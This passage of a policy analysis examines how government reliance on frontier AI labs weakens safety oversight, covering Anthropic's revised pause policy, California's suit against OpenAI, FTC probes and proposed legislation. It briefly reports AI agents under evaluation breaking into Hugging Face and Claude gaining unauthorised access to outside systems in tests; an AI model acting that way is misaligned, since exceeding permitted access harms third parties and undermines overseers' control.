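The evidence mostly supports Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had been pushing for it for about a year, so he started months before the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses". Hegseth wanted Anthropic to give up its limits on military use, and the company refused two days after it dropped the pause. The looser escape clause took effect even earlier, a few weeks before Palantir announced that Claude was available on secret networks, although Anthropic and Palantir must have been negotiating by then.

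OpenAI had also given itself more flexibility in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Pentagon did not depend on OpenAI at that time. Two labs with very different positions in government therefore made similar changes and gave similar reasons, which competition explains better than dependence does.

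The government's dependence on a lab may still have added to the pressure not to pause, since a long pause would let rivals catch up and make it harder for the lab to keep its limits on how the government uses its models. Anthropic hasn't said it reasoned this way. It argues that a lab that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research.

Investors probably influence Anthropic's safety commitments more than the Pentagon does. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic's agreements for computing power in the eleven months to August 2026 were worth up to $517 billion. A company with agreements that large can't easily stop selling new models, and Anthropic's Pentagon contract was tiny by comparison.

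Anthropic could also make the change without anyone's permission. Rost describes voluntary commitments as the mechanism that governs the most capable AI systems, and notes that they may be weak simply because the labs designed them to be voluntary. A company can rewrite such commitments whether or not an army uses its product.

### New promises and the November statement

Anthropic has strengthened parts of the new policy since February. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

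In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Days later Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down, and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. These are new development commitments, and neither man made them at a government customer's request. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

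The promises did not satisfy Anthropic's critics. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the dropped pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) named the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic's position on the pause has been what Kaplan said in February, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

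That answer would be stronger if Anthropic had pushed harder for rules that also bound its competitors. Williams and Freund made this criticism in March, though they acknowledged that the politics were difficult.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill under discussion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators who tested models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

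Government lawyers would struggle to prove to a judge that a catastrophe was imminent if the developer itself can't tell whether its model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic wrote in February that the science of testing models was not developed enough to give decisive answers, even about biological weapons, which the company had studied for years.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After criticism, and before the bill reached a vote, Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The promise left open how many state laws the next version would override.

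This looks like ordinary lobbying. Companies in many industries, including some that sell nothing to the government, draft bills in their own interest and offer them to legislators. Anthropic could not easily appeal to military need, because the D.C. Circuit had upheld its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain three weeks earlier. Some agencies wanted its newest models, which may have made legislators more willing to listen, but there is no public sign that those agencies asked Congress to treat the company leniently.

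### Grok 4's late safety report

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, the report on testing and safeguards that labs normally publish with a major model. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI and also runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. It released the model card on 20 August, six weeks after the model.

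The Pentagon announced its contract with xAI on 14 July, five days after xAI released Grok 4. Officials evidently did not require a published safety report before awarding the contract. Dependence can't explain this, because the department also had contracts with three other labs and had not yet built anything around Grok, so it would have lost almost nothing by replacing it. The officials buying the model probably cared about what it could do for the military and left the public documentation to xAI.

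Other labs were late too. That spring Google had published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. The rush to release new models seems enough to explain both delays.

The federal government became more protective of xAI as it used Grok more. In January 2026 Hegseth announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil. That same week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI after Grok users had made sexualised images of real people without their consent. By June the Justice Department was defending the company in the Mississippi pollution suit. This sequence would be expected if dependence shields a supplier, but the administration also strongly supported new data centres and might have taken xAI's side even if the military had never used Grok.

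### National security as an argument against state laws

States have passed most of the American laws that apply specifically to frontier labs, and the federal government has repeatedly tried to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That autumn supporters tried to attach a moratorium to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. A bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general objected (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left the measure out.

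In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that the United States was racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI and that excessive state regulation would hold American companies back. The Federal Communications Commission had asked whether it could use its own powers against such laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general also opposed that inquiry, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

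The national security argument depends on the country's need for a strong AI industry rather than an agency's need for a particular model, so it would apply equally to a lab that sold nothing to the government. The choice of a defence bill proves little, because legislators attach many unrelated measures to it, knowing that Congress passes one every year.

Lobbying and a general dislike of regulation can explain most of the federal effort. Its most prominent supporters were the White House adviser David Sacks and technology investors, whereas defence officials should have led it if military dependence were the main cause. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political group that raised more than $100 million and opposed a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that campaigns for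 AI safeguards.

The effort has not stopped states from regulating frontier AI. California's law has applied since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. All three cover large developers, whether or not they sell to the federal government. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations. California still required the company to publish a safety framework when it withdrew its promise to pause, but the state doesn't require labs to pause.

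### California sues OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued the company on 16 November, less than four months after it disclosed the break-in.

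Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He argues that this makes the company a public nuisance under state law, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also claims that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI responded that California was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled.

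Making OpenAI give up profits might do little on its own to deter violations. In the earlier example, a lab saved 8 by skipping its tests. If a court takes back that 8 every time, the lab gains nothing by skipping them. If regulators catch only half the violations, it keeps 4 on average. Violations are hard to detect here, and Bonta complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency leaves their true extent unknown. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would do more, if someone checked that the company obeyed it.

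California already had some hold over OpenAI. In 2025 the company needed approval from several officials, including Attorney General Rob Bonta, to restructure. In return for his approval, Bonta obtained a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI therefore can't rewrite those commitments on its own, the way Anthropic rewrote its policy.

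### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's, have also demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the break-in. Park reports that their demand arrived on the day the White House was pursuing voluntary cooperation. The attorneys general belong to the president's party, so partisanship doesn't easily explain why they took a harder line than the White House. But they have much less at stake in OpenAI's success than the White House does, and demanding that a company preserve documents requires almost nothing of a state.

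States have also sued OpenAI over its ordinary products. In June, Florida sued the company and Altman personally over ChatGPT, seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Boone counts at least eight states with lawsuits over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults. These cases concern consumer protection more than catastrophic risk, but they show that working for the Pentagon has not kept a lab out of state courts.

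The federal government has not always been lenient either. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating the labs. A day earlier, technology executives had signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves. The FTC then sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Each set of demands ran to 50 pages, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

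The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can enforce some voluntary promises. If a lab advertises a safeguard that it doesn't have, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deception. That is harder to do when a lab calls its goals non-binding, so Anthropic's new wording probably reduces its legal exposure as well as its obligations.

On 26 October, while Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Anthropic had warned in its share-offering documents that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny, and to Curi, the demand appears to confirm this. The evidence of disproportionate scrutiny is mixed. Anthropic was the only company the FTC named when confirming such demands, but its spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received them too. OpenAI, whose models the Pentagon was using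 in place of Claude, had received a document demand of the same length.

If officials are punishing a company they dislike, the investigation is poor evidence that federal oversight of safety is working. But Anthropic had also given the FTC a reason to ask questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed its break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

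### Which bodies acted

The table compares government bodies by what they did and how much they need the labs' models.

| Body | What it did | How much it needs the models |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Contracted with xAI before Grok 4 had a model card | Little in July 2025, heavily by 2026 |
| Justice Department | Backed xAI in the pollution suit | Argued on the military's behalf |
| Commerce Department | Forced Anthropic's newest models offline for about three weeks in June 2026 | Little itself, but parts of the NSA lost access |
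| FTC | Demanded documents and testimony | Little |
| California's attorney general | Investigated xAI and sued OpenAI | Little |
| Fifteen Republican attorneys general | Told OpenAI to preserve evidence | Little |

Most of the bodies that put pressure on a lab over safety had little to lose if its models became unavailable. Some belong to states that use the labs' products. California State University bought ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students in 2025, and Pennsylvania, one of the fifteen states, began giving it to state employees in 2024. But a university can change chatbots between terms, and neither state's attorney general answers to the officials who would have to arrange a replacement. How hard the product is to replace, and who decides on the penalty, seem to matter more than whether the state is a customer.

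California also depends on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue. By Lindblom's account, this dependence should have made its officials reluctant to act against them, but the state has passed a law on frontier AI and sued one of the largest labs. Bonta is elected separately from the governor and may gain votes by confronting an unpopular industry.

The Commerce Department is the main exception to the pattern, because its order interrupted a model that another part of the government badly wanted. Officials acted over a weakness in the model's guardrails against hackers, which was a national security concern. They might be slower to act over a missing safety report.

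California's suit could be a better test. If the state wins an order delaying OpenAI's next model, the Pentagon will have to wait for it too, and the Justice Department could then intervene on OpenAI's side, as it did for xAI.

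## Rules that could keep the limits and restore oversight

Dependence tends to protect a lab's use limits and weaken oversight of its development commitments. Good rules would preserve worthwhile limits while keeping the lab open to inspection and punishment. Most of the rules that people have proposed or governments have tried do one of these well and the other badly, so they work better in combination.

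### Second suppliers and replaceable models

In 2018 the Pentagon planned to buy most of its cloud computing from a single company, under a ten-year contract called JEDI worth up to $10 billion. Google dropped out of the bidding after its employees protested. Microsoft won in October 2019, Amazon sued, and in February 2020 a judge halted the work. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. In December 2022 it gave contracts worth up to $9 billion in total to Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

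With four contracts, the Pentagon could buy from another company without starting a new competition, but an office that had built its software on Amazon's cloud would still have to rebuild parts of that software to switch. A second source lowers the replacement loss, S, only if engineers have already connected it and staff have practised using it.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how a military could design its systems to rely less on any one supplier. State-owned software would send each task to a commercial model, convert the answer into a common format, check it against the military's own rules, and pass it to a person who can approve or reject it. The software would also record which model and version produced the answer. The military could keep an old version running, return to one after a bad update, or switch to a weaker model if a supplier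 withdrew. Wei and Shu propose that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, left or failed certification.

The design is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment with it. It would probably work better for summarising documents than for agents, whose developers tune long chains of instructions to how one model behaves. It also can't remove refusals that a lab has trained into its model, though it could send the task to a different model.

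In the original bargaining example, S was 35. If the new software cuts the cost of switching from 15 to 2, and competition raises the value of the alternative from 80 to 90, S falls to 100 − (90 − 2) = 12. The government can now credibly exclude a lab when exclusion is worth 20 to the public, and the lab can still keep a limit that costs the government 10. But a buyer has no reason to stop reducing S at 12. If the alternative improves to 95, S falls to 7 and the lab can no longer keep the limit. Wei and Shu intend something like this, since they want red lines to belong to the state rather than to the supplier.

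Keeping a spare model ready also costs money. If the preparation costs 4 a year and cuts the loss from losing a supplier from 35 to 7, it pays for itself when the government expects to lose a supplier more than once every seven years. It is worth more if the government also values being able to punish a lab. But the spare has to be independent of the companies that supply the first model. The Pentagon got Claude partly through Amazon's cloud and then prepared to bring in OpenAI's models the same way, which did not reduce its dependence on Amazon.

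### Use limits in law

If second sources take away the lab's leverage, a statute could hold the limit instead, whichever supplier the government uses.

Congress has mostly asked the military for information about AI weapons, which helps legislators notice problems but doesn't forbid anything. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes its policy on autonomous weapons, and one passed in 2024 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of such weapons. The defence act for 2026 included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

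The House came closer to a real limit on surveillance in April 2024, when it passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. The bill didn't mention AI models, but it would have covered much of Amodei's main example, the analysis of data that the government can lawfully buy. A ban on these purchases would also be easier to enforce than a ban on "mass surveillance", because a purchase leaves an invoice, whereas the only record of an analyst's query may be a log that few people can read.

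A statute on autonomous weapons would be harder to write. Michael's examples of a drone swarm and a hypersonic missile suggest that a flat ban would need exceptions, and a limit justified by the unreliability of today's models may be wrong in three years. Congress could let the defence secretary waive the ban for a named system and notify the armed services committees, and could make the ban expire unless legislators renew it. Two of the main sections of the Great American AI Act, a draft federal law on frontier AI from June 2026, would also expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

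Once a use is illegal, every contract with an "any lawful use" clause prohibits it. It also becomes much harder to call a lab a supply chain risk for training its model to refuse that use, since the model is refusing only what the law forbids. But someone outside the chain of command has to be able to check for violations. The records that Wei and Shu want the military to keep for its own purposes would help, if Congress gave inspectors general and the intelligence committees access to them. Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, so the government's logs may be the only evidence that anyone had broken the law.

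Until Congress acts, buyers could write limits into their own tenders. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) recommends making compliance with the laws of war a condition of bidding and giving bids extra credit for features such as auditability. Contracts would also bind suppliers to repeated legal reviews and to any changes those reviews require. If every bidder has to offer the same limit, no lab loses the work by insisting on it. But a buyer can drop the requirement from the next tender, and Hegseth pushed in the opposite direction in his January memo. The article treats procurement partly as an interim measure ahead of binding rules.

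None of this makes a lab keep its promises about testing. A use statute helps oversight only indirectly, by letting the government depend less on the lab without losing the limit.

### A regulator that doesn't need the product

The US Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons and promoted civilian nuclear power, and from 1954 it also regulated the safety of civilian reactors. Critics thought it was too lenient with an industry it was trying to create. In hearings that began in 1972, some government researchers said they doubted that the reactors' emergency cooling systems would work as promised. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving civilian safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and weapons and research to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

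After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, despite the division. Congress had also left the weapons factories, the plants the military needed most, outside the new regulator's authority. They stayed under the department that depended on their output, and that department largely regulated itself.

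One of those factories was Rocky Flats in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores of nuclear bombs. In June 1989 the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Environmental Protection Agency raided it. Production stopped that year, and in 1992 Rockwell, which had run the plant, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The country had no other factory that could make the cores in quantity, and it went without one for decades. Rocky Flats shows that an agency that isn't responsible for weapons can act against a plant the military can't replace, and that the country can lose a military capability as a result.

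*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three main frontier AI bills in Congress would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. That would separate the regulator from the Pentagon, but the Commerce Department also promotes American business, so this would partly repeat the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) sees a similar danger in a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. She argues that by presenting AI policy as a matter of national security, the framework casts the leading labs as "indispensable partners rather than regulated parties".

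A separate agency can also answer to the same president. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although Congress had designed the commission to be independent. A president who wants leniency for a lab has less power over state attorneys general and private plaintiffs.

An agency that both uses and tests a lab's models is not always lenient. In June 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's newest models and was also one of the bodies testing the company's repairs to their guardrails against hackers. It judged the first repairs inadequate, though it has its own reasons to care about those guardrails.

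The main objection to a regulator that ignores S is that it will sometimes do more harm than good. If excluding a lab benefits the public by 20 and harms the army by 35, the country is 15 worse off. Agencies already make exceptions for excluded contractors, and a similar exemption for defence would deal with this problem. The defence secretary could ask in writing, with a copy to Congress, to keep a particular system running for 90 days, and would have to ask again when the time ran out.

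Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording who made each such decision and any warning that person overrode. Officials could classify the record's contents but not its existence. An official who has to sign for a risk may still accept it, but the Defense Department could no longer get leniency through an unrecorded phone call.

Nationalisation would make the separation harder, because the government would then build the model, use it and regulate it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests recreating the separation inside a government project. One team would manage the risks and another would estimate them, while a board with authority from Congress could refuse to let the project train a new model.

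### Penalties and repairs that don't stop the service

Fines and repair orders can punish a lab without taking its model away from the army. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down a system, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A regulator could use these controls to restrict the public version of a model while the army kept its own.

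*House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* reports that the bill would set penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. Anthropic's annualised revenue in April 2026 was $30 billion, or about $82 million a day, so the ordinary penalty would take at most 2.4 per cent of its daily revenue and the emergency penalty about 24 per cent. The bill would generally cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems. For a lab that earned exactly that, a penalty of $2 million a day would exceed its entire daily revenue. Fixed penalties can therefore take a larger share of revenue from smaller labs, including those that might become second sources, and a penalty set as a share of revenue would be fairer.

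State penalties are much smaller. New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. At its April rate, Anthropic would have earned that in less than 20 minutes. Such a fine may embarrass a large lab, but it won't cover the cost of the tests the lab skipped.

A repair order can do more, and the government loses less from it if the military has kept the previous version of the model. Suppose a lab releases an untested update worth 100 to the army, and the previous version was worth 96. If the regulator orders the update withdrawn, the army goes back to the old version and loses 4 instead of S until the tests are finished. This works only when the old version is sound. If both versions share the fault, the army has to turn to another supplier or ask for an exemption.

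The government also has to avoid refunding the fine through the prices it pays the lab. Federal purchasing rules generally bar contractors from charging fines to cost-plus contracts, but a lab bidding on a fixed-price contract can raise its price without giving a reason. A second bidder is probably the best protection against such an increase.

### Heavier duties for the suppliers that matter most

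After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest American banks to write *resolution plans*, or living wills, explaining how they could go through bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation review the plans. In April 2016 the two agencies rejected those of five banks. That December they decided that one of the five, Wells Fargo, had still not fixed its plan, and barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank businesses until it did. These restrictions limited the bank's expansion but left its customers' accounts open. The agencies lifted them the following April.

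An AI lab's plan would list the government tasks that rely on its model, the replacement for each, and how long the switch would take. It would also name who could run the model if the lab went bankrupt or lost the right to supply it. After the Pentagon decided to remove Claude, it had to search for the model in its contractors' software. With a plan like this, it would have had at least the start of a list of where Claude was used. A lab with a bad plan could keep its existing government work but win no more until it fixed the plan.

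It is harder to decide which labs should have these duties. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and others introduced it in July, set different requirements for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Size is a reasonable guide to how much harm a lab could do, but it predicts S poorly because a small lab might have the only model cleared for a secret task. Replacement time would be a better trigger for continuity duties, which could apply, for instance, to any model that an agency would need more than 90 days to replace.

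That trigger would also answer part of Khan's objection to audits and tests before release. She calls them a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets just as it tries to reach the frontier. If heavy duties keep new labs out, the government has fewer alternatives and a higher S. Under the trigger, a new bidder that no agency relies on would not have to write a continuity plan.

If the government officially recognises a supplier as critical, investors could come to think it will always rescue that supplier. Leicht thinks OpenAI would like them to believe this. A plan may also go unused in a real emergency. The Swiss authorities had prepared for the resolution of Credit Suisse, but when the bank was failing in March 2023, they arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead. A lab's plan would be more credible if the military practised it, for example by running a week of real work on the second model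 every few months.

### Inspectors who can order repairs

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone equipment, opened a centre in the English town of Banbury in 2010 so that British engineers with security clearances could examine its products. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by British security officials oversaw it. The engineers found serious flaws in how Huawei wrote its software. They also struggled to confirm that the code they examined matched the code running in British networks. In 2019 the board reported that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems the board had described the year before.

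The centre could report a fault but could not order Huawei to fix it. In July 2020, after American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips, the British government banned phone companies from buying its 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove any they already had by 2027. Ministers expected the measures to cost up to £2 billion and to delay the 5G network by two to three years. The government had learned a great deal about Huawei's equipment from ten years of inspection, but replacing it was still expensive.

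Inspectors of AI labs would face the same matching problem, because they must test the same model that customers use. They also need a way to issue orders based on their findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give a supervisor the authority to stop a system, and they call a stop "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

Current proposals differ on who should inspect AI companies. The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside the companies, Hashim and colleagues report, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent verification organisations. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, argued for a competitive market of verifiers because technology changes faster than any law. In such a market, labs might choose the verifiers who are easiest to satisfy. Microsoft paid the firm that assessed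 its government cloud, and the firm's support did not reassure the federal reviewers.

Some rules would reduce this risk. The Great American AI Act draft would have auditors examine a lab twice a year and at the request of the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. Auditors would have to refer any case of imminent catastrophic risk to the attorney general. Khan suggests that the government might do the audits faster and more independently itself, since there are only about five frontier labs. Without waiting for Congress, the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues.

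Inspectors need enough staff to evaluate every model before release. Under OpenAI's June proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release, but it could not block the release, and the lab could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Suppose five labs each release four major models a year, and one team needs six weeks per model. A team could finish eight a year, so two teams would finish 16 of the 20, and the other four would be released untested. If the rule instead made every release wait for the evaluation, those four would be late, and the army would be among the customers waiting for them. Defence officials would then have a reason to ask for a bigger budget for the inspectors.

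Anthropic proposed a tougher system eight days after OpenAI proposed its own. As Khan describes it, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, as aviation regulators can with an aircraft. The bill Anthropic circulated in October would have given the government much less power, because officials would first have had to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court.

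### Leaving without a crisis

A lab that refuses a use should be able to leave without endangering an operation or losing the rest of its business. Existing rules cover part of this. A standard clause in federal service contracts lets an agency require up to 90 days of service after a contract ends, during the handover. The European Union's Data Act requires cloud companies to keep a service running while a customer moves to a competitor, and limits the notice the customer must give to two months.

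Neither rule fits the Anthropic dispute well. The Pentagon needed about seven months to move its classified work off Claude, so 90 days would have been too short. The European rule protects a customer that wants to leave, rather than a supplier. A rule for AI models could require 180 days' notice from either side and keep the old terms in force until the notice period ends. This would prevent the lab from cutting off the army in the middle of a war and prevent the army from using the model during those months for the purpose the lab had refused. This is roughly what happened with Claude during the bombing of Iran, but only because Amodei had offered to help and the Pentagon had no replacement ready.

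The duty to keep serving takes away some of the lab's leverage, so the lab needs protection from punishment outside the contract. According to DLA Piper, the whistleblower section of the draft Great American AI Act would protect employees and contractors who report violations. That protection would not extend to a company that openly refuses a contract term.

Two courts looked at much the same events and disagreed about why officials had acted, so a ban on retaliation would be hard to apply if it depended on motive. Congress could avoid that dispute by limiting what officials may do. Under such a rule, an agency could drop a supplier over a term the supplier had disclosed and exclude it from work where that term mattered, but could not exclude it from anything else because of the term. Congress would also have to narrow the word "manipulate" in the 2018 supply chain law to cover only concealed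 or malicious acts, as Judge Henderson read it.

Officials would object that some refusals show they can't trust a supplier. They could still act on evidence of sabotage, hidden changes or foreign control, but they could not treat an openly stated limit as one of these.

### What the current bills and state laws would do

The FRONTIER Act began as the core of the Great American AI Act draft. Representatives turned it into a bill in seven weeks, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described that as fast for Congress on any subject. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte's name is not on the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in December 2026, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. None of the three is law yet, unlike the New York and Illinois acts.

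| Measure | Who checks the lab | What the government can do about a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Set safety standards and block a release |
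| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly the lab, which publishes its safety framework and reports incidents | Fine the lab |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 | Enforce disclosure and audit duties |

All five deal with how labs build, test and release models. None would write Anthropic's two limits into law, and a state could not tell the Pentagon how to use a model. Even if Congress passed the strongest of these bills, the military's use of AI would still be left to contracts.

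The SAFE AI Act draft would do the most for oversight. It combines civil penalties with emergency power to stop a dangerous model, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), so a regulator would have an option between a warning and a ban. CAISI could also limit how fast every lab's capabilities grow. This would weaken one of the worst incentives dependence creates, because a lab could spend three more months on tests without letting its rivals catch up.

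The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Victims don't have to weigh the army's needs when they sue, so liability is a useful check on government leniency. But it may not cover much military work. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military supplier can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about.

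Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest weakness. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Pentagon removed Claude and adopted its replacements in less than half that time, so agencies could become dependent on a new model well before the regulator had inspected it. The FedRAMP case suggests that a reviewer will find it hard to reject a product that agencies already use. Congress could reduce this problem by limiting agencies to small trials of a new model until someone has reviewed it.

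The MONITOR Act would check models before anyone depends on them, when the government can most easily refuse one. But an official who controls a lab's licence could use it to make the lab drop a use limit. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, in which the White House has decided who may have new models. The bill would protect limits better if approval depended only on published safety tests and a lab could appeal to a court.

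Another dispute is whether federal law should override state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework should replace state laws because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but worse than nothing if it included the override. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

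The burden of a patchwork of state laws is real but currently looks modest, because the laws are similar. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the main elements of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Khan's worry about timing seems more serious. If Congress cancels state laws before federal inspectors and tests exist, nobody will enforce anything in the meantime. States are also especially useful when the federal government depends on a lab, because state officials aren't responsible for finding the army another model. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft would all leave stronger state laws in place.

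### One refusal and one violation

Congress could combine the best parts of these designs. A statute would ban mass surveillance of Americans and restrict autonomous weapons, with exceptions that the defence secretary must report. The military would keep a tested second model for every important task. A regulator outside the Pentagon would have inspectors in the labs and could impose fines, require repairs and, as a last resort, order exclusion. Either side could end a contract with 180 days' notice, and the government could not punish a lab's refusal in any other way.

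A lab supplies the army with a model worth 100. A second model is worth 88, and switching to it would cost 3, so S is 100 − (88 − 3) = 15.

If an official asks the lab to search purchased data to learn the habits of millions of Americans, the lab can refuse because the statute forbids it, without relying on its leverage. The statute also prevents the official from getting the same service from the second supplier. If the official finds a way to do it anyway, an inspector general should be able to see the search in the logs.

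The army then asks for drones that choose their own targets while defending a remote base, which the statute allows. The lab thinks its model is too unreliable and refuses. The army values this use at 20, which is more than S, so it gives notice and starts moving to the second model. The lab serves out the 180 days under the old terms. It values the limit at 40 and loses only a contract worth 5, rather than the 65 it might have lost under the threats of 2026, so it has no reason to give in.

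The army still gets its drones if the second lab agrees to supply them. People who want labs to prevent such uses will see this as a serious defect, and they would be right if the legislature had chosen badly. The lab keeps some influence, because the army would accept a milder limit under which it lost only 10, and the lab's public refusal might persuade legislators to reconsider the exception.

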